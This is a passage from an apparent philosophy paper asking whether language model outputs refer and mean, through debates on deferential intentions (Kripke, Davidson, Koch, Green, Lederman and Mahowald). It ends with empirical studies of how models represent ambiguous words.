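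Ostertag tries to repair the explanation by supposing that ordinary speakers defer to experts, in this case chemists, who say "water" when H2O is present. But oxygen is present whenever H2O is, so this doesn't settle which of the two "water" means. Supposing that chemists say "water" only when pure H2O is present would exclude oxygen, but it is false, since chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure.

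If only what chemists say in scientific exchanges counts, ordinary speakers must defer to those uses and ignore the rest. A naïve externalist, who wants to avoid talk of speakers' beliefs and abilities, has trouble explaining how they do this. Even scientific usage varies. Ostertag cites Michael Weisberg's observation that a chemist who asks for more warm water for a water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but her request would mean something different in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

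Ostertag considers, in a footnote, the objection that an explanation of why "water" refers to H2O need not deal with every possible rival. He answers that once everybody knows that oxygen shares the word's history, citing that history no longer explains anything, whether or not one accepts the contrastive account.

Mandelkern and Linzen have a better reply. Air also contains oxygen, and people did not call air "water". A full history of the word includes occasions when speakers withheld it, and these distinguish H2O from oxygen. But this history includes people who could tell one kind of stuff from another, so it is richer than naïve externalism allows. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that. They deny that every speaker must be able to recognise water, which is compatible with some speakers having been able to.

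Intention therefore still has a role in the argument, though not mainly as deference. Early speakers presumably intended "water" to refer to the liquid, and that intention could be what kept the word from referring to oxygen. A later speaker who intends to use "water" for whatever earlier speakers used it for relies on them to have excluded oxygen.

Deference matters in explaining why a historian refers to the emperor by "Napoleon" and the aardvark owner does not. Both got the name from people who used it for the emperor, so its earlier history does not explain the difference. The explanation must be that the historian kept to the earlier use and the owner did not. Ostertag does not show whether keeping to it takes a positive intention or only the absence of a contrary one. He sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have referential intentions, or if reference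 does not require deference after all.

### Davidson on being understood

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Donald Davidson argued that speakers can mean something by their words without following an established convention. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, who says "epitaphs" when she has epithets in mind. Davidson's main example is Goodman Ace, a writer of radio comedies who talked like this on purpose. A magazine profile imitated him with phrases such as "the pinochle of success". People easily understand this phrase because pinochle, a card game, makes no sense in it, and the word sounds like "pinnacle".

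Davidson calls the literal meaning of an utterance its *first meaning*, and identifies it by the order of the speaker's intentions. When Alexander the Great stood between Diogenes and the sun, Diogenes asked him to move. Diogenes may have wanted Alexander to interpret his words in a certain way so that Alexander would get out of his light, and perhaps wanted that so that posterity would have a good anecdote. The first meaning is the interpretation at the start of this series, which Diogenes intends Alexander to reach partly by recognising that intention. It is usually the meaning a dictionary would give, but when Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs", the first meaning is epithets.

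Davidson considers three plausible principles about first meaning: that the meanings of utterances depend systematically on their parts, that speaker and listener share a way of interpreting them, and that speaker and listener have learned the relevant conventions in advance. He thinks malapropisms are compatible with the first two principles but not with all three. Communication requires the speaker and listener to agree on how to interpret the speaker's words, but in principle they need not speak the same language.

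This does not let people mean whatever they like. Davidson accepts Keith Donnellan's point that a speaker cannot intend to mean something by a word unless he believes his audience will interpret it that way. Alfred MacKay had criticized Donnellan's theory by comparing Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty, who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument". Donnellan answered that he could end his reply with "There's glory for you" and readers would understand him, because MacKay's comparison had prepared them.

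Hattiangadi and Schoubye put the same kind of limit on what Sita can say in Toronto. Both they and Davidson require an intention to be understood, but Davidson does not also require an intention to conform to the community's usage. Ace illustrates this better than Mrs Malaprop. She presumably thinks that "epitaphs" is the correct word, so she intends both to conform and to be understood, and doesn't notice that she has only been understood. Ace uses "pinochle" for something he knows other people do not use it for, and he is still understood.

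Green (2001) argues that malapropisms do not require such a radical conclusion. Davidson himself explains metaphor by distinguishing what words mean from what speakers mean by them, and Green thinks the same distinction is enough here. Mrs Malaprop meant epithets, but her word meant epitaphs. This also fits how listeners work out what she meant, since they have to think of a similar-sounding word and recall what people normally use it for. Davidson dismisses correct usage of this sort as philosophically uninteresting, but it matters to a tester who wants to know what a model's words stand for in a community. Ace shows that a speaker can communicate without deferring, but not that his words then lose their usual reference.

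### A regress for beginners

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars raised a difficulty for the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" is itself a sentence about that word, so a learner must understand the sentence before she can obey the rule. To understand it she needs a second language, but that language also has rules, so she needs a third, and so on. Nobody could learn a first language this way. The same difficulty arises for intention if a child must understand a rule in words, and intend to follow it, before she can use "red" meaningfully.

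Sellars answered that there is a middle case between obeying a rule and happening to conform to it. Adults who know how to use "red" encourage a child's correct uses and discourage the others. Her speech then fits the pattern of correct use because that pattern shaped it, although she does not intend to fit it. He compared this to the honeybee's dance, in which each step occurs because of how the whole dance evolved, not because the bee has the whole dance in mind.

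A defender of the intention can reply that the regress begins only if the intention is explicit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply in a similar way to the more general worry that they over-intellectualise language. On their account, a speaker implicitly intends to say that something is so if her thought that it is so explains why she speaks. She does not need the concept of a convention or of meaning, so a child can have this intention.

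The reply stops the regress, but it presupposes that the child already has thoughts for her words to express. Sellars, who held that people acquire conceptual thought along with language, would not accept this. The reply also makes the intention so modest that it may be hard to distinguish from a well-trained habit. Because of the regress, a first language can't require an explicit intention to follow its rules, but it could still require an implicit one.

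### Meaning from practice and reproduction

Grindrod suggests that people asking whether a model's text is meaningful should start from theories of how words have meaning, such as those of Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan, because words, unlike perceptions, belong to a system that existed before the speaker used them. People usually start from theories of how mental states come to be about things and ask whether the model has such states, and Grindrod argues that these are the wrong theories to apply.

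Evans held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Some members are producers, who can recognise the bearer and add new information from dealing with the bearer. Others are consumers, who only draw on the information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, and that it uses names meaningfully even though it depends on human producers, just as people today can talk meaningfully about Aristotle. As evidence that models have taken in the information, Grindrod cites research in which they classify what a name stands for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, the task is to label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation.

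But Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, explaining that Evans needed it mainly for signs with more than one meaning, and that something like Michaelson's futurism might handle those signs instead. The condition may also be needed to distinguish people who take part in the practice from those who only have the information, such as a linguist who studies a dialect without speaking it.

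Millikan explains the meaning of a word or grammatical form by why people keep reproducing it. Sentences that state facts survive partly because they often give hearers true beliefs, which is useful to both speakers and hearers. A particular statement has this function if the function helps to explain why somebody produced it, whatever the speaker had in mind and even if the hearer does not believe it. The ants' tracks fail this test because their resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. On Grindrod's reading, a model passes because it has learned from a huge record of words serving their functions, and training makes it sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word where they did.

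Grindrod wants to exclude a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the previous word, because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do. But many programs are possible between this one and a modern language model, and Grindrod does not say how deep the analysis must be before a word's function explains the output. Grindrod does not claim to have refuted the intention requirement in general, and ends by suggesting that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning and that models take another.

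### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that people need to defer in order to refer. They think that philosophers have confused epistemic deference, such as believing what botanists say about elms, with semantic deference, such as wanting one's word "elm" to refer to whatever botanists use it for. Epistemic deference is plainly sensible, but in their view reference does not depend on semantic deference. They add that Putnam never mentions deference in the paper that philosophers usually cite for it. He says that people rely on experts to tell what is gold, which is epistemic deference. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, disagree and argue that externalism and semantic deference are intimately related.

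Cappelen and Deutsch argue by counterexample, as Kripke did against descriptions. Someone who ignores doctors and thinks religious gurus are the real experts on arthritis still refers to arthritis. People talk about tall things without difficulty, though there are no experts on being tall. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, everyone else could still have used the word "quotation".

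They turn to Kripke's requirement that speakers defer to one another. They imagine a theorist called N. Chomsky, a cruder version of the real linguist, who thinks that the idea of reference is incoherent. He never forms an intention to refer to what other people refer to, but his words work well. They also imagine Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself not to have this intention. His neighbour tells him that her new baby, Alpha, wakes up at night. Alfred insists that he will mean whatever he wants, and then complains that Alpha screams too much. He still seems to be complaining about her baby.

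These cases are strong evidence against requiring an explicit intention. They are weaker evidence against requiring the implicit kind that Kipper and Soysal define, because someone can reject the theory of reference and still be disposed to accept correction. Suppose Alfred learns that the screaming comes from Alpha's brother. If he says he was wrong about Alpha, he is letting his neighbours' use of the name decide whom he was talking about. Cappelen and Deutsch expect a reply like this, and say they can stipulate that Alfred refuses to do whatever a critic counts as deference.

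But the more Cappelen and Deutsch stipulate about Alfred, the less obvious it is that he refers to Alpha. If no fact about which child the neighbours call "Alpha" would ever change what he says, it is doubtful that he is using their name at all. Cappelen and Deutsch only conjecture that he would still refer to Alpha. Their examples are compatible with the weaker condition that Alfred has no settled contrary intention, since he boasts that he can mean what he likes but never gives "Alpha" a new bearer.

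They also deny that deferring is enough. If Bob uses "dog" for cats, Max cannot make his own word "dog" stand for cats just by intending to mean what Bob means. Presumably they would also say that Luke could not make "Peano" refer to Gödel by deferring to his tutor's private habit.

### The case of Madagascar

Evans found a real example of a name whose reference changed although nobody meant to change it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked it up from other people's reports, misunderstood them and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as they did, and later Europeans meant to use it as he did, but today it refers to the island. So intending to preserve a name's reference is not enough to preserve it.

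Kripke replied that in this case a present intention to refer to the island overrides the link to the original usage, because people use names to communicate with the speakers around them. He left the details for further work. Cappelen and Deutsch object that Marco Polo did not decide to depart from local usage, and that a speaker's intention to talk about something does not normally change what a name refers to. By Kripke's own account, Luke's "Peano" still refers to Peano when Luke is looking at Gödel's portrait. Perhaps a mistake changes the reference only after it spreads through a community. The explanation would then involve many speakers over a long period, and Cappelen and Deutsch think it would not also require each speaker to keep deferring.

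Everyone in the "Madagascar" story intends to use the name as others do, so the case does not show that the intention is unnecessary. Someone who uses the name today as geographers do conforms to present usage, even though that usage began when someone tried to conform and failed. A model could likewise intend to use a name as some group does and be mistaken about how they use it.

The table shows what a tester could conclude about a model's words, if the test is sound, after finding or failing to find a deferential intention.

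| View | The model has the intention | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's condition | Its names can refer, if the chain behind them has not gone wrong as with "Madagascar" | Its names do not have their usual reference |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It may have settled which usage it follows, but "bat" and "she" still need specific intentions | Its words mean nothing, though readers can treat them as meaningful |
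| Davidson | Not enough, unless it also intends an audience to understand it | Its words can still have meaning, if it intends an audience to understand it |
| Sellars | It has more than a beginner in a first language needs | Its words may still have meaning, if training has fitted them to the pattern of use |
| Evans and Millikan, as Grindrod applies them | Its words have meaning, but because of practice or reproduction | Its words can have meaning all the same |
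| Cappelen and Deutsch | Not what makes its words refer | No obstacle to reference, if the right causal connections exist |

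## What might do the intention's work in a machine

When a historian writes "Napoleon," the name refers to the emperor because the historian keeps to the use he learned. Several philosophers think that a machine can keep to a use without intending anything, but they disagree about what would make it do so.

### The model's design

Koch assumes that models have no intentions. On his reading, the purpose of Kripke's condition was to exclude people like the aardvark's owner, who deliberately put a name to a new use. People are free to continue a practice or abandon it, so their intentions matter. Koch argues that a machine's builders can get the same result by making a system that doesn't depart from the usage it learned. He thinks they have done so, because training a network to predict human text leads it to apply names as the writers did, and the names in its output then refer to what they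 referred to in the writers' texts.

If this is right, a model's "Peano" can refer to Peano even when most of what the model writes about him is false, just as Luke's does. The argument also covers words other than names. Kripke thought that people fix the reference of "gold" by pointing at samples and using the word for whatever substance nearly all of them are made of. Later speakers, he thought, pick up the word as they would a name. Drawing on Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch extends this to any word that people could introduce by pointing at examples and meaning "things of that type", including "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. A model gets these words from people who have already fixed what they stand for, so it could refer to gold without ever having had contact with any.

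The argument also doesn't depend on Kripke's version of the causal theory. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. This explains "Madagascar", since most of what people associate with the name now comes from the island. Evans meant something like beliefs by "information", and Koch assumes models lack these. But Koch follows Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever in treating such details as a by-product of Evans's interest in human speakers. He suggests that a model's statistics about the words surrounding a name could play the role that beliefs play in people. The name would then refer to the dominant source of the writers' information.

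In a footnote, Koch concedes that continuing human usage is a contingent feature of language models, because someone could train a system to deviate from it. The concession matters because predicting text is only the first stage of training, and developers go on changing the network afterwards. A user can also tell a chatbot to call an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch could answer that the user has supplied the contrary intention in that chat, and that the name keeps its reference everywhere else. That seems right, but it weakens the claim, because the design would then ensure only that the model follows human usage by default. One would have to check the later training and the conversation for anything that had overridden that default.

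Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), objects to Koch's statement that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. His first objection is that a network represents words as vectors based on their distribution in a large body of text, which does not appear to be how people learn or use words. Some psychologists may think it is, but somebody would have to show that they are right. His second objection concerns what speakers do with words. A training text may record someone apologising, giving a warning, or looking at a beach ball and describing it as red. A model that cannot see cannot describe a ball in front of it, and Koch does not claim that models have the cognitive sophistication to apologise or warn.

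Koch replies that his claim is about what the builders made the models to do, not about whether models and people work alike inside. Very different mechanisms can do the same thing. He accepts that models can't see beach balls, but the causal theory was meant to allow for speakers who cannot recognise what they are talking about. A person who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

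These replies answer both objections, but the phrase "the same way" still poses a difficulty. If it means "with the same reference", Koch has assumed what he needed to show. If it means "in the same positions among other words", training plausibly achieves that, but Koch needs a further argument to get from a word's position to what it stands for. He argues that the positions come from people who were using the words to refer to things, and that nothing in the machine breaks the connection.

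Green also thinks that Koch's requirement for human speakers is too weak. Suppose a woman who has often mentioned Obama tells her friends that she had no intention of referring to anyone by that name. They would start to doubt that she had been referring to him, even though she never formed a contrary intention. Green therefore thinks it more plausible that human speakers need a conforming intention, usually an implicit one, whenever they use a name. Koch could accept this and keep his conclusion about machines, because a model's design operates every time the model produces a word, unlike a resolution that someone makes once and forgets.

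### Belonging to a language

Green reaches a conclusion like Koch's with a different argument. He uses J. L. Austin's term *phatic act*, which means uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar, whether or not one understands them. Green could perform such an act by uttering "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to its grammar. For example, he might treat the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, and agree that if "anakimbia" is another verb, then "Mbwa anakimbia" is also a sentence. If the dog was barking, he would have said something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on how it settled.

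Models have acquired a great deal of grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. He thinks critics confuse what a speaker means with what the words mean when they argue that a machine's words are meaningless because it lacks communicative intentions. His proposal covers words such as "if" and "some". Koch's does not, because nobody introduced those words by pointing at examples.

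It also leaves some things unsettled, which Green accepts. "Aristotle" can refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes will usually show that a model's text is about the philosopher, but where nothing shows this, there may be no fact about which man it means. What "The metal is not warm enough" means depends on whether someone is keeping a plate of food warm or working iron. Green does not want to attribute such projects to a model, and expects its users to supply them.

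Koch's answer draws on Austin's notion of a phatic act, in which a speaker utters words that belong to a vocabulary, and utters them "as belonging to" it. Koch takes this to require an intention that the sounds count as words of that language. In an example he borrows from Indrek Reiland, a competent English speaker coughs and makes a noise indistinguishable from "go", but she has not said "go". The captured soldier who recites a line of German verse does utter a German sentence, but Koch thinks this is only because the soldier intends to. On his view, if models have no intentions, they perform no phatic acts.

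The two examples support less than this. The cough shows that making the right sound isn't enough, but Green already agrees, since the speaker's knowledge of grammar had no influence on her cough. The soldier is a problem for Green if grammatical sensitivity is necessary, because he may not know enough German to be sensitive to its grammar. His case shows that an intention can make sounds into words of a language, but it leaves open whether something else could too.

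A third example of Koch's is more damaging. Suppose he invents a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and somewhere there happens to be a person called that. Koch knows English grammar, yet he hasn't referred to this stranger. Green might say that the name was never part of Koch's vocabulary. But Green would then have to explain what makes a name part of a speaker's vocabulary, and the obvious answer is that the speaker got it from people who used it, which is the history Koch's own account relies on. Knowledge of grammar may help explain why a model's outputs are sentences, but it can't explain why "Peano" stands for one man and not another.

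Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, gives the language itself a larger role. On what Pepp calls a subjectivist view, an utterance's meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces it. On a consumerist view, it comes from the language in use, whatever its users believe or intend. Pepp argues that human speech has both kinds of meaning and that a model's text has only the second. According to Pepp, people who call machine meaning an illusion have considered only the first. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, approaches the subject through Keith Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of description theories.

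Pepp's distinction lets us say that a model's words have meaning while admitting that something is missing. When Luke writes about Peano, we can ask what his words mean and also what he meant by them. With a model, on Pepp's view, we can ask only the first question. But a consumerist still has to say what makes an output a use of one language rather than another. For example, if a model has learned from both British and Canadian writers and outputs "There is something in the boot", the consumerist has to say what makes the sentence British or Canadian English.

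### The designers' purposes

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that the outputs have meaning but denies that any chain of communication carries it to them. Wheeler thinks that a network does not pick up names in training as Kripke's speakers do, because the texts only provide data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, for which it doesn't matter that Kant was making claims. (He partly relies on ChatGPT's own statements about how it works, which are weak evidence.)

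According to Wheeler, the system's outputs have meaning because people designed it to produce true and relevant answers. When his thermostat shows 70.3 °F, it displays a truth without intending anything, because its makers built it to do so. In another of his examples, Wheeler and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an e-mail account to which their bank's computer sends offers for "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Yet each message is for one particular Samuel, because the bank and its customers share a general intention that the names in such messages stand for particular people.

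Wheeler also considers an exact duplicate of a trained network that comes together by accident. He adapts the case from Davidson's story of Swampman, a physical copy of Davidson that lightning creates in a swamp. The duplicate would write the same sentences as the trained network, but Wheeler thinks they would not be true, because nobody designed the duplicate and it did not learn from what people wrote. So he agrees with Koch that human texts are needed, but disagrees about how they contribute.

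The comparison with counting does little to weaken Koch's argument, which is about the words produced. Printing, like counting, doesn't depend on what Kant claimed, but the printed copies still refer to whatever Kant referred to. A language model also produces words, whereas someone who counts "and" produces a number.

Wheeler's proposal may also be closer to Kripke's condition than it looks. A thermostat's makers decide what its numbers stand for, but a chatbot's designers have made no such decision about "Peano" or "elm". If the designers' purposes give these words their meanings, those purposes must be general, such as having the system use English words as English speakers do. This is a deferential intention, which the designers hold on the machine's behalf.

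If the designers' intentions stand in for the machine's, the meaning of the outputs depends on what the designers happened to want. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine two teams that build identical models. One team wants to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, and the other wants a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

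Names raise a further problem. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT in effect treats a name as a very detailed description, much as the theories Kripke attacked do. If so, the model's "Gödel" should refer to whoever best fits what people have written about Gödel, and in Kripke's story that is Schmidt. The designers' general intention could prevent this if it was an intention to follow people's use of the name even where the descriptions are wrong.

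### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea, which they associate with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. Their version, *bibliotechnism*, holds that a model's outputs have at most derived meaning, the kind that copies have. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and it does so in every printed copy without anyone having to intend it for each one. If a page falls out of the book and flies into a faulty photocopier, the name on the photocopy still refers to Shakespeare.

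But models write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is not obvious how a new sentence could be a copy. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string means nothing, because the words came together by luck. They then imagine a program that replaces the name in a human sentence with another name. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something, although perhaps nobody has thought it before. The new sentence gets its meaning from two histories, that of the name and that of the rest of the sentence.

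Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new text can have derived meaning if the program responds to some suitable feature of human texts and passes that feature on. A rough test is whether texts with the feature would lead to outputs that have it, and texts without it would lead to outputs that lack it. They choose intelligibility as the feature rather than grammaticality, because a sentence such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Modern models nearly always write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very plausibly write gibberish.

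This fills a gap in Koch's account by describing what a design must preserve for whole sentences to have meaning. But Lederman and Mahowald do not analyse intelligibility further. If a sentence is intelligible when readers can find a meaning in it, the account relies partly on readers, whom it was supposed to do without.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem of their own, the *novel reference problem*. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name so that they could guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably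 no training text uses it for him, so its reference can't be copied from an earlier use.

In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Here even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this, and their argument assumes it, but they did not test it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four other places where a bibliotechnist could look for human intentions. The first is the feedback that people give in later training, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training could do the task nearly as well. They use the story of the two teams as an objection to the second, the designers. The third is the user who wrote the request, but a random process might produce the same request, and they think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer. They find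 the fourth, the reader, the most promising. This option follows a theory by Cappelen and Dever, but it would still have to explain why words that the wind draws in sand have no meaning when a reader would understand them equally well. A bibliotechnist could also deny that the new names refer to anything, but would then have to call apparently meaningful text meaningless.

The alternative is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, would accept this if the intention explained the model's behaviour well. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. But explaining why a person buys a cup of coffee in terms of cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that the person wants coffee. Lederman and Mahowald think that models' use of new names resembles the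 coffee case. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, though they do not claim that interpretationism is true.

How much more confident we should be depends on whether the intention explains what the model does. The description of Marion Starlight does not single out Robespierre, since Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him. If the name refers to Robespierre, something beyond the description must have selected him, and an intention would do that. If there was such an intention, then restarting the conversation many times from the same point and asking who Starlight was should produce the same answer each time. If some answers were "Robespierre" and others "Saint-Just", it would seem that the model had never settled on anyone.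 Lederman and Mahowald give one conversation and do not report repeating it in this way.

Even a positive result would not be evidence of deference, because inventing a name for Robespierre starts a usage, whereas deferring means intending to follow an existing one. A positive result would also affect Koch's argument, which relies on models being unable to intend to use a name differently from other people. Koch says that if models do have mental states, the prospects for reference only improve. But a model that could name Robespierre "Marion Starlight" on purpose could presumably also redefine "Napoleon" on purpose. Like a human speaker, it could then have a contrary intention, which its design would no longer rule out.

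### Meaning that readers supply

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would accept none of these substitutes. They think the outputs have only the ersatz meaning that readers supply, but that people can still acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

People can learn chemistry from a language model, which they can't do by reading messages into clouds. Presumably this is because training connected the model's outputs with texts whose writers knew some chemistry and meant what they wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this connection and still deny that it amounts to meaning. Lederman and Mahowald, who appeal to the same connection, hold that if a body of text seems meaningful, that is some evidence that it is, though not conclusive evidence.

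Suppose that, before the rise of chemistry, the people of Twin Earth wrote texts identical to those on Earth but used "water" for XYZ rather than H2O. Two networks, one for each planet, that started with the same parameters and learned from these texts in the same order would end up exactly alike, and both might write "Roses need water". Nothing inside either network would connect "water" with H2O rather than XYZ. One might conclude that the sentence has no meaning until a reader on one planet or the other supplies it. In a more extreme version, the other community uses what look like stories about wheat to talk about ships, and somehow all the patterns among the words stay the same.

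The case works against the view that patterns among words are enough to fix what the words refer to, but Koch, Wheeler, and Lederman and Mahowald do not hold that view. On their accounts, one network's "water" refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ because the two networks have different histories. Similarly, two photocopied pages can carry the same marks and refer to different things because their originals did, and nobody concludes from this that neither page refers to anything.

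If the case showed that the networks' words are meaningless, it would show the same about the words of Putnam's two speakers, who are in the same position. Yet Putnam concluded that their words refer to different liquids, not that they refer to nothing. A defender of intentions may reply that each speaker intends to talk about the liquid she drinks and washes in, whereas a network does not interact with any liquid. That difference is real, but it disappears for words that people know only from reading. Luke and his counterpart on Twin Earth have each read the same article about someone called "Peano". Each intends to use the name for the man the writer meant, and nothing in their minds distinguishes the two men. Luke refers to our Peano because his article came from Earth. If a human's intention can depend on history to determine which man he refers to, it is unfair to object that a network's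 words depend on history too.

Luke's intention would matter more if he had several histories to choose from. Suppose he read a pile of unlabelled texts from both planets. He could decide to use "Peano" as the writers on Earth do, even if he could not tell which texts were theirs, and his word would then have a single referent. A network trained on the same pile would have connections to both men. Its design would lead it to continue both usages, which look identical, and Green would presumably call its word ambiguous. Sometimes the conversation would settle the reference, for instance if the user lived on Earth and asked about a local mathematician. Real training texts are a similar mixture on a smaller scale, since they come from communities that use "boot" and many other words differently. The proposed substitutes can explain how a machine keeps to a usage when there is only one, but they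 do less to explain what would make it follow one community rather than another.

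## Objections that a language model could not have the intention

Luke, given a pile of unlabelled texts from two planets, could decide to use "Peano" as the writers on Earth do. A language model that could form such an intention would have a way to follow one community rather than another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no language model can form it, because of how these models represent text, are trained and select words. If they are right, there is no point in testing for the intention.

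Their argument relies on their account of implicit intentions, which requires a speaker's thought to explain why she speaks. Sita has two concepts for "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment, and she means whichever one the belief that leads her to speak is about. Similarly, Luke defers to the writer of the article he read because the concept of Peano he got from it explains his uses of the name. He would need a second concept to call an aardvark "Peano".

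The account requires separate internal representations that explain the words a speaker produces, but it doesn't require them to be in a brain. Researchers can look for them inside a network, so experiments can check much of the case against models.

### Tokens and vectors

Hattiangadi and Schoubye see the tokenizer as the first obstacle. A common tokenization method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in the training text. A vocabulary built from English text is likely to include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". These frequent strings are often not words or other meaningful units. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model loses even the information about which units are meaningful.

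Tokenizers cause problems when they split text in awkward places. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3's tokenizer keeps "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41", which they think helps explain why models can struggle with arithmetic. But a model can still process a split word as a whole, because the pieces spell it in order and later layers can combine them.

People also have to find the units of meaning in speech. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to infer where the words begin and end. They cite experiments suggesting that human learners and computational models use similar statistical evidence to find these boundaries. If receiving language without marked units of meaning ruled out intentions, children could not have intentions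 either.

The second objection concerns ambiguous words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. Even if this vector caused the model to write "bat", it could not determine which one the model meant. Similarly, the model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name.

This is true of the vector that enters the network. *Trick or Neat* (2025) used Llama-3 and Gemma to examine sentences that may or may not be ambiguous, and reported that the ambiguity could not be detected from the first layer's vectors, which the context has not yet changed. But self-attention changes the vectors in later layers. According to Stone and Stojnić, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" at first vary only slightly and at random, and training then pushes some of them in one direction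 because this helps the network predict nearby words such as "tennis" and "serve".

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far apart the vectors move. They paired sentences that use the same word in unrelated senses, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". For each pair they took the word's two vectors, a and b, at every layer and calculated the cosine distance between them:

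d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Scott and colleagues also ran a swapping experiment. They copied the word's vector from one sentence into the other, let the network continue, and checked how many of its ten most probable next tokens now matched those for the first sentence. For this experiment they used only pairs whose top-ten lists originally had less than 40% in common.

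| Model | Distance: early, middle and late layers | Matching tokens after a swap: early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 (means) | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 (medians) | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 (medians) | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

The vectors are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer together, but the predictions keep diverging. In GPT-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 and then 16.5. So the distance between vectors can understate what a network distinguishes. The swaps in the middle layers are the most informative. The high figures for the late layers are less surprising, because the network computes its next-token scores directly from the last layer's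 vector, so copying that vector also copies the prediction.

These results refute the claim that a model has only one vector for an ambiguous word. They are weaker evidence that the vectors differ because the word's senses differ. These networks process text from left to right, and in one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the vector for "bank" cannot reflect the river. Part of the measured distance must therefore come from other differences between the sentences.

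Scott and colleagues ran a control on Llama, comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words, so word order alone does not explain the result. Comparing "bank" in two different sentences about rivers would have been more informative. They also discarded pairs for which a model's predictions barely differed, so their figures do not measure how often models tell senses apart.

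Tests of models' answers fill some of this gap. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) asked models whether two sentences used a word in the same way, and the models clearly separated two senses of "bat" and four of "bank". *Inspicio* (2026) summarises a larger 2025 evaluation by Meconi and colleagues, in which the best systems, such as GPT-4o, came close to specialised programs for identifying word senses but did worse than expert human annotators. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites an overview by Navigli that reports persistent failures on rare senses. A model that confuses a rare sense with a common one may be unable to intend the rare one, but this is no reason to deny it every intention about words.

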